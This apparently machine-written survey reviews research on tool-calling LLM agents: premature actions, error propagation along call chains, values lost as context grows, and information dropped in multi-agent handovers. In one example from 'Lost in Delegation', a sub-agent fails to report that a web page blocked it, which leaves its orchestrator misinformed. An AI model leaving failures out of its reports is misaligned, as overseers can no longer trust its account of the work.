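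Another way to prevent premature actions is to hide tools until the agent needs them. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave each tool a contract listing the values it requires and the values it produces. A search program starts from the values the agent already has and finds the shortest chain of tools that reaches the goal. The agent sees only the first tool in that chain, and the program searches again after each call.

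Suppose a user wants to move a dentist's appointment to 4 pm. The tool update_event requires an event ID, which the agent doesn't have but can get from search_events. The agent therefore sees only search_events first, and then only update_event. It never sees create_event or delete_event, though they are also calendar tools.

Babu and Iyer compared this method with five others on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, using four models and a library of 100 tools. They counted an action as premature if the tool writes, sends, updates, shares or deletes and the agent chose it too early.

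| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task | Premature actions per task | Tools visible per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Every tool whose required values are available | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 | 5.73 |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.90 |
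| Only the next tool on the chain | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 |

With all 100 tools visible, the agents took only about 12 premature actions in 408 runs. Nearly all of these came from Nova 2 Lite, which still completed every task. The higher success rate therefore came mostly from preventing other wrong choices. Weaker models accounted for most of the gain. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate rose from 48 to 94 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all the tools visible.

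Hiding only the tools that couldn't run yet also eliminated premature actions, but success fell from 83 to 65 percent. Babu and Iyer attribute the drop to tools that could run but didn't help reach the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the full list included the same tools. Perhaps the agents planned better when they could see the tools for later steps.

The near-perfect result is weak evidence of the agents' own ability to order tool calls, because the search program did the planning and left them one tool to choose from. The result also depended on complete contracts and a clearly defined goal. The test probably didn't measure whether the agents passed correct arguments either, since each tool returned a prepared result for the task.

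The shortest chain can also leave out a check that a policy requires. For the leave request, submit_leave needs only the employee's ID, the type of leave and the dates, so the shortest chain is get_employee followed by submit_leave, and the agent would never see get_balance or check_conflicts. A developer who knew the policy could prevent this by adding "conflicts checked" to the values that submit_leave's contract requires. *Contract2Tool* (2026) studies whether software can learn contracts from evidence about how tools behave. That evidence would reveal a policy only if the tools' documentation or past runs reflected it.

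### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

Developers can also leave all the tools visible and instead control when the agent sees each instruction. *One Step at a Time* compares giving an agent a whole written business procedure at the start with having a server provide it one step at a time. The server releases the next step when the agent reports that it has finished the current one. The comparison covers 15,475 runs by four models in 13 areas of business, such as handling dangerous goods and admitting patients.

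The paper counts a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments. A separate measure, path consistency, is the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of calls.

| Model | Adherence, whole procedure | Adherence, one step at a time | Consistency, whole procedure | Consistency, one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
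|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 53% | 58% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 65% | 78% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 70% | 77% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 74% | 79% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, but part of the increase follows from the design, because an agent can't see later steps until it reports on earlier ones. When the researchers required every expected tool instead of half, adherence fell from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5. They consider this stricter measure unreliable because the benchmark doesn't record which tools each task really needs.

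Of these measures, only consistency takes order into account, and it shows whether runs are alike, not whether they follow the right order. An agent that always submitted a leave request before checking for conflicts would be perfectly consistent. On the dangerous-goods procedure, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one. The increase in consistency was statistically significant only for GLM 5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

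Giving agents the procedure one step at a time reduced the share of correct answers they reached without following it. In a task about vetting business customers, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. With step-by-step delivery, the share fell to 8 percent for Ministral and to zero for the other models.

The drawback of giving an agent one step at a time is that it can't look ahead. Correct answers from adherent runs fell by an average of 21.6 points on a video-classification procedure with many branches. An agent that can't look ahead also repeats any mistake in the order of the written procedure. In a pilot run of a customer-service procedure, agents escalated cases before they reached the instruction that would have resolved them. Correct answers were 14 points lower than when agents received the whole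 procedure, and swapping the two instructions reduced the difference to 4 points.

### How an error spreads along a chain

When calls depend on one another, a mistake in one can make the next one wrong. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* separates this effect from the difficulty of the calls themselves. It uses chains of up to eight calls in which each tool takes a number and returns another. The model has to pass the number it has just received to one tool if the number is even and to another if it is odd.

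The researchers ran each chain in two ways. In one, they replaced the model's history with a correct one before every step, so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect it. In the other, the model continued from its own calls, right or wrong. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents search for tools, uses the same two conditions under the usual names, teacher-forcing and free-running. The comparison gives three quantities:

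p = share of calls that are correct after a correct history

g = share of calls that are correct after the model's own history

L = 1 − g/p

The *propagation loss*, L, is the share of the model's accuracy lost to its own earlier mistakes. If p is 0.60 and g is 0.45, L is 1 − 0.45/0.60, or 25 percent. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Calls in the chain | p | g | L |
|---|---|---|---|
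| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

Accuracy falls by about a fifth between chains of one call and chains of eight when the history is correct, and by three quarters when the model works from its own history. The loss levels off after six calls, but the figures for eight calls come from only 23 chains. ALLaM-2-7B, another small model, had almost the same loss (0.684) on chains of six.

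The error counts at each step also suggest that earlier mistakes cause later ones. On six-step chains, Llama made 21 errors at the first step in both conditions. With a correct history, it made about 20 at every later step, but with its own history the number rose to 40. The history grew in both conditions, so its length alone can't explain the difference.

Larger models lost much less, partly because they made few mistakes that could spread. Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 steps. Llama 3.3 70B made seven errors on chains of four calls, but six were at the last step, where they couldn't affect later calls. On chains of six, its loss was 0.19, although that estimate is based on only 12 chains. Short tests can therefore make a model seem unaffected by its own errors because it makes them too late to affect other calls.

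### Why exact matching can't detect recovery

These losses come from exact matching against a fixed reference trajectory. Suppose the current number is 14. Because 14 is even, the model should call the first tool, which would return 37. It calls the second tool by mistake and gets 52. The next call in the reference uses 37, which the model never received and can't calculate because the tools' formulas are hidden. Even if the model then follows the rule and passes 52 to the first tool, exact matching marks the call as wrong.

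After the first mistake, the model has almost no chance of matching the reference again. None of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce about 0.006 returns to the reference across the 580 cases where the model had another step left. The score therefore doesn't measure how well a model reasons after a mistake.

This makes g largely predictable from p. If every call after a mistake counts as wrong, a call counts as correct only when it and all the earlier calls were correct. For a chain of two calls with p at 0.692, this gives 0.692 for the first call and 0.692 × 0.692, or 0.479, for the second. The average is 0.585, close to the measured g of 0.592. For a chain of eight, the same calculation gives 0.147, against a measured 0.174. The high propagation loss therefore mainly reflects how early the models made their first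 errors, and much less how they behaved afterwards.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate *severity*, the proportion by which a mistake lowers accuracy on later calls. The estimates were 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for ALLaM. Under exact matching, severity has to be 1, because no later call can count as correct after a mistake. The usual checks on the fitting procedure showed no problems.

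*Conditional scoring* avoids this problem by counting a call as correct if it continues properly from the value the model actually has. In the example, passing 52 to the first tool would count as correct. The researchers rescored their saved responses without running the models again.

| Model | Severity, exact matching | Severity, conditional scoring | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.149 | 0.021 to 0.268 |
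| ALLaM-2-7B | 1 | 0.316 | 0.066 to 0.503 |

A severity of 0.149 means that a model that got 60 percent of calls right before a mistake would get about 51 percent right after it. Most of the apparent damage under exact matching therefore came from reasonable calls that could no longer match the reference. The intervals are wide, so the true effect could be very small or much larger.

Under conditional scoring, a high score no longer means that the task succeeded. If the leave agent looks up the wrong employee and then makes three otherwise correct calls with that employee's ID, it scores three out of four even though it books leave for the wrong person. Conditional scoring measures how well the agent handled each step, so an evaluator also needs to check whether the user got what she wanted.

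The researchers argue that the problem affects any benchmark with a fixed reference, but they tested only tools with hidden formulas. In ordinary tasks, an agent can often recover. A leave agent that has the wrong ID can call get_employee again with the right email address. Its later calls can then match the reference, although the whole sequence would still fail an exact-match check.

The study also provides no direct evidence about the selection-adherence gap. In steps with a correct history, the models made 389 errors, all of them wrong choices of tool, and never miscopied a number. This is the reverse of the gap, and it follows from the design, because choosing the tool required applying a rule while the argument only required copying. The researchers prepared a version in which the model would have to transform the number first, but they didn't run it.

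ALLaM's results need particular caution because it tended to choose the opposite of the tool that the rule required, so it wasn't really doing the task. Its propagation loss on chains of six is almost the same as Llama's, but that loss doesn't reflect occasional mistakes by a model that mostly follows the rule.

### Whether mistakes make a model worse

Even with conditional scoring, both small models were less accurate after a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect, *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. Asking the model to check its own work didn't fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped Gemma 3 12B, but this works only when later steps don't need earlier information. With this approach, the leave agent would eventually lose the employee's ID.

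*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the research found self-conditioning in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of size. The effect disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The experiments used simple lookups and running sums, so they don't show whether thinking removes the effect when an agent has to choose among many tools.

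Larger models do seem to handle tool errors better. In *MENTOR* (2025), which describes a method for training small models to imitate larger ones, the small model's accuracy was 73.2 percent without an invalid tool call and 43.4 percent with one. For the large model it learned from, the difference was only 0.5 points. Harder problems probably explain some of the small model's drop, since they also make invalid calls more likely. The stronger models also recovered better in the experiments with planted errors, which avoid this confound.

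A model can lose a correct answer by making more calls. In one of *MENTOR*'s examples, the small model had the right result, 1.0, after three calls. It then made two more calls to check that result, but made them incorrectly and chose the later result over the correct one.

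## What agents lose as the context grows

An agent may need a value long after first seeing it. Suppose a manager asks the leave agent to book summer leave for 30 people in one session. The agent makes 30 calls to look up the employees, 30 to check their balances and 30 to check for conflicts before it submits any requests. Call 1 returns one employee's ID, E-1042, and the agent needs it again in call 91, when the context also contains the results of 89 other calls.

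### Four ways to lose a value

The agent can call submit_leave at the right time and still fill it in wrongly, for any of four reasons.

| What happened to the value | What the context holds at call 91 | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | The result of call 1 is gone | E-1024, an ID it made up |
| Overlooked | E-1042 is there, among 29 other IDs | E-1047, a colleague's ID |
| Summarized | "A week's leave from 3 August" | 10 August as the last day |
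| Outdated | 7 August from her first message, 6 August from a later one | 7 August as the last day |

The agent chooses the right tool in all four cases, so tool recall doesn't change. The made-up ID will probably cause an error, but the other three calls will run. A developer can tell the cases apart by looking for the correct value in the exact text the model received before call 91.

A growing context probably hurts an agent's accuracy in filling in arguments more than its accuracy in choosing tools. Applications normally resend the tool schemas with every request, while an ID needed for an argument may appear only once.

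Truncation happens because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is the context window, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept only the most recent tokens when a run outgrew the model's window. Other software clears old tool results earlier, since they take up the most room. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), tool results made up 56 percent of the tokens in a coding agent's context, and tool calls another 28 percent.

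*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes a method that replaces each old result with a placeholder showing which tool the agent called and with what arguments. The placeholder for call 1 would show that the agent had looked up the employee by email, so the agent could repeat the lookup. But the agent couldn't safely recover a lost request number this way, because calling submit_leave again would file a second request.

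An agent can also fail to use a value correctly in a tool call even when that value is still in its context. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy fell by 13.9 to 85 percent in longer contexts, even when all the relevant information was still there. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Many agents summarize old text to save space. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that this is the default in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Summaries are a poor source of arguments because, as *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains, exact numbers and exceptions are the first things they lose. *KVMem* (2026) gives a general argument for why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a summarizer C turns two different histories into the same summary:

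C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

When two histories produce the same summary, the agent can't tell from it which history is its own. If the leave ends on 7 August in one history and 10 August in the other, and both summaries contain only "a week's leave from 3 August", the agent has to guess the end date. Choosing carefully what to keep helps only partly, because the agent writes the summary before it is clear which values later calls will need. Summaries also get worse as histories get longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes a model that produced short and inconsistent summaries when it had to compress 96,000 tokens.

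*You don't need long context* (2026) suggests storing the full history outside the context and giving the agent a tool to search it. The agent can then recover any value, but it still has to notice that something is missing.

### Old values that outlive new ones

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested what happens when a fact changes after an agent has read it. They used 40 questions that require facts from several documents, put the documents in a folder and altered at least one fact for each question. As soon as the agent had read the altered file, the software restored the original, so the agent's context no longer matched the file. When nothing changed during the run, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The table shows how many they got right when the file changed.

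| Model | No warning | Warning that the file changed | Old and new text shown | Context corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

An agent that got no warning could learn of the change only if it happened to reread the file, so many of those failures are weak evidence about the model. But agents also failed after seeing both versions. GLM 5.2 had the new text in its context and still gave the wrong answer nine times out of 40. The perfect scores come from the researchers' own system, Concord, which replaces the outdated text or makes the agent reread the file.

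The test scored final answers, not tool calls, but an agent that answers from an old value would presumably also pass that value as an argument to a tool. The runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so an outdated value can mislead an agent even when the context is short.

Research on agents' long-term memory has similar findings. *STALE* (2026), which tests models on 400 scenarios with conflicting memories, found that a model could recognize a memory as outdated and still not act on the newer one. *StaleBench* (2026) found that whether the model used the current version depended on the order of the old and current versions and on whether it could see their dates.

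### FuncBenchGen and the effect of restating values

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, which generates tool-calling tasks to test whether agents can carry values from call to call. It first builds a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way links with no loops. Each node is a function, and a link means that one function can use another's output.

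The model gets a list of functions with invented names such as func_yep, some starting values and the name of a variable to find. It is never given this graph, so it has to work out the links by matching each function's output type to the other functions' input types.

Every variable is a random three-digit number, so the model can't know it from training. If any input to a function is wrong, the function returns a wrong number with no error message, and the agent may then pass that number on.

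The researchers varied how many calls a task required, how many links its longest chain had, and how many irrelevant functions the list included. These are the success rates for the three task sizes.

| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
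| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

If each of GPT-5's calls had been equally reliable, its 72.5 percent score on five-call tasks would imply about 53 percent on ten calls and 28 percent on twenty. The real scores were well below that, so its calls became less reliable as the tasks grew. But larger tasks also had longer chains of dependent calls. Among tasks with ten required calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90 percent when nine functions all fed directly into the last one, and less than 30 percent when the longest chain had four to eight links.

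Irrelevant functions did the most harm when they could use the outputs of the required ones. In one of GPT-5's runs, the agent obtained a correct value in its fifth call but used the output of an irrelevant function in its ninth. The correct value was still in the context, so the agent had overlooked it.

Maekawa and colleagues sorted the faulty calls into four types. Calls to nonexistent functions and calls with the wrong number of inputs together made up no more than 2.6 percent of any model's errors. In 79.6 percent of GPT-5's faulty calls, the agent used a variable whose value it hadn't obtained yet. In the other 20.4 percent, it gave a wrong value for a variable it had already obtained. Errors of this last type made up between 17.9 and 33.2 percent of each model's faulty calls across all seven models.

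Most of the errors were calls made too early, which are failures of order as much as of arguments, although the paper's summary emphasizes "incorrect or stale" values. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong values were stale. An agent could use a stale value if it called a function with a bad input, called it again correctly, and then used the first result.

These figures don't measure the selection-adherence gap, because the researchers didn't count a call to an irrelevant function as an error.

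They then tested a simple remedy in which each function returned, along with its own output, a list of every value the agent had obtained so far, including wrong ones from faulty calls. The list contained nothing the agent hadn't already seen. On tasks with five required calls and up to 40 connected but irrelevant functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent. The design implies 80 runs in each condition, so 15 more runs succeeded with the list. Most of the other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

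The restatement test is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and failure because it kept the tasks and the model the same. Longer tasks have more calls, more chances for an early mistake and usually more dependencies, and any of these could explain why agents fail them more often. The lists also made the context longer, so success should have fallen if length itself had been the main problem.

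It is less clear which problem the lists solved, because the researchers didn't report how the types of error changed. The lists put old values close to the next call, which would help an agent that had overlooked them. They also showed which values were still missing, which would discourage premature calls. The researchers saw a similar pattern with ten required calls. In the session with 30 employees, however, the list itself would become long, and the agent could overlook a value in it.

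### Details that arrive over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) also kept the information constant and changed only when the model received it. They took complete requests from existing benchmarks, including tool-calling requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. These are the tool-calling scores for six of the 15 models.

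| Model | Original request | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |

Models that got all the pieces at once did as well as with the original request, so the new wording did not hurt performance. The length of the context did not cause the drop either, because in a smaller test GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse when the request came in only two pieces.

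Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had all the details. They filled the gaps with assumptions and kept relying on them after the real values arrived. This resembles the leave agent's outdated end date, except that here the outdated value is the model's own guess. The score covers whole calls, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were in the arguments. Many probably were, because the first piece of the request gives the user's general aim and the later ones fill in details.

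The researchers tried restating information too. The table averages four kinds of task, one of them tool calling.

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |

The recap contained the same list as the all-at-once version, so the only difference was the conversation that came before it. After that conversation, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower, even though the recap gave them every detail before their final answer. Restating the right values therefore helps, but it doesn't fully cancel the effect of earlier wrong answers.

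*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested a problem closer to the leave agent's. The final call needed an argument, such as the location of an office, that had appeared early in the conversation, either in a user message or in a tool result. Other turns brought the conversation to a total of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens.

| Model | User gave the value: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | Tool returned the value: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
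|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 99% | 38% | 19% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% | 28% | 87% | 32% |
| ToolACE-8B | 24% | 10% | 91% | 29% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 15% | 5% | 82% | 4% |

With the same amount of text, Llama 3.1 70B got the call right 99 percent of the time when the user had given the value and 19 percent when a tool had returned it. The three smaller models did better with tool results, at least in shorter conversations. So the source of a value can matter as much as the length of the conversation. These models are now old, and the score again covers the whole call.

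Newer models still do worse on follow-up requests. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests, dropped on the first follow-up, then recovered 3.2 points to reach 68.6 percent on the second. If the growing context were causing a steady loss, the score would have kept falling. The drop may also be partly a scoring error, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that correctly reused them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with document search and found that at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy when a question was spread over several turns.

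### Longer tool lists and longer results

Tool schemas also take up context. Kate and colleagues took 858 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and added irrelevant tools until the list reached 120,000 tokens, or about 741 tools. On requests that originally came with several tools, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, depending on the length of the list and the position of the right tool. Llama 3.1 70B's ranged from 20 to 95 percent.

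With short tool lists, the most common mistakes were subtle, such as a wrong parameter. As the lists grew, the weaker models increasingly broke the required format or called the wrong function. A long tool list can therefore narrow the selection-adherence gap by making selection worse.

*HumanMCP* (2026) measured only tool selection, on which three small models lost roughly 9 to 10 points when the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. A list can also become too long to use. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent using a Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and with 200, but none with 2,000, because the schemas no longer fitted in its context.

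Which tools are on the list also matters. Snorkel AI's *Evaluating multi-agent systems in enterprise tool use* (2025) used four near-duplicates of each correct tool, written by a language model. One request was for four English sentences in the International Phonetic Alphabet. One near-duplicate accepted no more than 15 characters, another lacked a parameter for the text, a third didn't offer that alphabet, and the fourth didn't support English. An agent could reject them only by reading their parameters, so choosing one of them is an example of the "parameter-blind" selection that *TRAJECT-Bench* describes.

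In an in-house study at Snorkel AI, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano became less accurate as researchers increased the number of tools from three to 100 and then to the full set, while GPT-5's accuracy held steady. The company acknowledges that the sample was small, partly because it dropped every case in which any of the models had a technical error. The result still suggests that a long list of similar tools is a problem mainly for smaller models.

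*Tool-space Interference*, by Easterbrook and Payne at Microsoft, describes a problem that can arise when users connect tools from different developers. Tool-space interference occurs when adding a reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse at its task. Payne and colleagues examined 1,470 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools, and found several likely causes. Some tools had the same name, which makes the model provider's software reject the request. Others had names that were hard to tell apart, such as "search", "web_search" and "google_search". Many servers offered more than 20 tools, although OpenAI recommends staying well below that number.

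Some tools returned more than 128,000 tokens in a single result, which is more than fits in GPT-4o's context window. One such result could push E-1042 out of the leave agent's context. The survey describes the servers and doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes with them.

Models can also miss a value in a long tool result even when it fits in the context window. Kate and colleagues asked models questions about hotel, flight and car-rental data that a tool had returned. When the result grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 69 to 64 percent, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74 to 35 percent. Every model did better when the relevant record was nearer the end.

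These tests of long tool lists, long results and many turns don't score arguments separately. Kate and colleagues name wrong parameters as one type of error but don't count them. So it is still unclear how much a longer context widens the gap.

### Is length itself the cause?

Context length alone poorly explains the errors of the strongest models in 2026, although their success still falls steeply on very long tasks. The clearest example of that fall comes from Zeng and colleagues, who kept 15 tasks the same but enlarged the environment, for instance by adding courses to a university website or products to a shop. They measured the environment's size by the number of tokens an agent would have to read.

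| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Truncation may explain part of the drop for Opus 4.5, because the largest environments didn't fit in its context window. But Gemini 3 Flash also did badly, and its window holds more than a million tokens, so truncation can't explain its result.

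But larger environments also meant more work. In one run, the agent had to search a shop with more than 200 products but read only the first 100 and concluded that none qualified. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read. In such cases the agent lacked a value because it had never looked for it, not because it had lost it.

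Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Nine models carried out the same operations, such as updating account balances, with either their full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent with the full history and about 50 percent with the shortened one.

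Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work. It is stronger evidence that truncation hurts performance than that context length doesn't. The models were also fairly weak, and the tasks were artificial.

Other evidence suggests that performance depends on how hard a value is to find and use. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even at the same total length. Liu and colleagues saw models use outdated facts in runs of only a few steps.

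The remedies Zeng and colleagues tried also suggest that shortening the context alone isn't enough. In the 128,000-token environments, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 38.7 percent of runs without any remedy. Clearing old tool results raised this to 40 percent, and summarizing them lowered it to 36 percent. The largest improvement, to 49.3 percent, came from letting the model write a program that called the tools. This kept long results out of the context, but it also let the program pass values directly from one call to the next, so the model didn't have to copy them.

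## What changes when several agents share the work

Dividing a task among several agents is another way to keep each context short. One agent, the *orchestrator*, usually receives the user's request, assigns parts of it to sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent has fewer tools to choose from and less text to search. But it now depends on a message written by a model for values that a single agent could have looked up in its own context.

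### One handover, step by step

Suppose the leave agent becomes an orchestrator with three sub-agents. One looks up employees, one checks balances and conflicts, and one submits requests. The first two have finished, so the orchestrator has the employee's ID, E-1042, and confirmation that nobody else on her team is away.

1. The orchestrator picks the sub-agent that submits requests, which is the right choice.
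2. It describes the subtask: "Book annual leave for E-1042 from 3 to 10 August 2026."
3. The sub-agent calls submit_leave and copies 10 August into end_date.
4. It reports that the system accepted the request, and the orchestrator tells the employee that her leave is booked.

The sub-agent followed its instructions exactly. It never received the employee's remark that she would be back at work on the 10th, so it couldn't have worked out that her leave ends on the 7th. The team called all four tools, so its tool recall is perfect.

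An identifier can be lost in the same way. If the orchestrator writes "book her leave from 3 to 7 August", the sub-agent doesn't have the employee's ID, and the tool for looking it up belongs to another sub-agent. The sub-agent then has to ask for the ID or invent one.

A handover between agents has the same structure as a tool call. In *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025), the orchestrator names a sub-agent and fills in a single free-text field, main_objective. An orchestrator can therefore select the right sub-agent and still give it a wrong argument. A schema check won't catch the mistake, because any text is valid in that field.

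A handover can also mention a requirement but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewing agent reports that a message lacks the necessary approval. The handover text mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the message. A leave team could skip its conflict check for the same reason.

A sub-agent's report can also leave things out. The prompts in *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), which studies policy compliance in bank casework divided among agents, tell the orchestrator that it will see only a sub-agent's written report, "not what it saw or did". *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which studies agents that search the web, describes a sub-agent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests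 that ran into the same block. In another run, the orchestrator rejected a sub-agent's correct publication date for a novel, 2016, because it believed the date was 2022.

When one agent hands work to another, the software sometimes loses the message before the receiving model can read it. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report about PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agent teams. PraisonAI added the user's message to the history only after the model had processed the handover, so the receiving agent never got the message.

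### How often a handover loses something

The most direct measurement comes from *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests seven models on building agents for businesses, such as one that reviews contracts for policy violations. In the researchers' own system, an orchestrator interviews a simulated client and passes the coding to a sub-agent through two free-text fields, "task" and "context". The orchestrator's instructions state that the contents of an attached document arrive in a field named file_data. If the sub-agent never learns that name, its program can't open the documents.

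Srivastava and colleagues checked the handover messages and finished code of 292 builds. In 29 of them, the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on. The name mattered only in the three of seven tasks that involved attachments. Those tasks accounted for 126 builds, so the failure rate among them was 23 percent. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had no such failures in 18 builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to pass the name on in four builds each, and the three weaker models in six to eight each.

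In one case, Opus 4.8 told the sub-agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three plausible field names, all wrong, and the finished program never received the contracts it was supposed to review.

The researchers also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. None of those 54 builds failed to read attachments. This is close to a comparison of one agent with several, but the coding tools also supplied the specification as a file and differed in other ways.

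On the contract-review task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Part of that difference probably comes from the models, since weaker models lost the name more often and would have scored lower anyway. Another 25 builds got the output format wrong for reasons other than the handover. In 19 of them, the orchestrator had never asked the client for the format, and in the other six, the sub-agent had the right information but still made a mistake.

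Other studies find similar losses with other kinds of information. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write the prompts for a team of sub-agents. The models left out background that several roles needed, and in one scenario they sent two pieces of handover information to the wrong role 23.7 and 26.6 percent of the time. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger effect that Li and Wang measured on financial casework with a 32-billion-parameter model. The rate at which policy facts were weakened rose from 0 percent with a single agent to 85 percent with an orchestrator and sub-agents. Those facts were rules the agents had to follow, so the result is weak evidence about losses of dates and IDs.

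Teams also fail to pass on what their tools return, though this is probably not their main problem with evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigned 1,709 labels to failures in using tools or evidence. Of these, 300 were for an agent ignoring a relevant result or not sharing it, and 780 were for agents failing to find the evidence or linking it to the wrong person, step or question.

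### Eighteen ways to organize the same work

Bogavelli and colleagues tested whether dividing the work makes agents better or worse at office tasks. They wrote 60 requests for each of two workflows. One workflow handles requests for time off, with eight tools and, when a team does the work, three sub-agents. The other routes customers' requests, with 31 tools and a team of nine sub-agents. The tools return long, messy results in which the relevant value is often hard to find. Six models attempted every request eight times in each configuration.

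The 18 configurations combine four choices:

- **Structure:** a single agent, an orchestrator whose sub-agents communicate only through it, or an orchestrator whose sub-agents can also ask each other for help.
- **Style:** the model's built-in function calling, or ReAct, with written reasoning before each action.
- **Memory:** the complete record of earlier tool calls, or only a summary from each agent. The ReAct agents always had the complete record.
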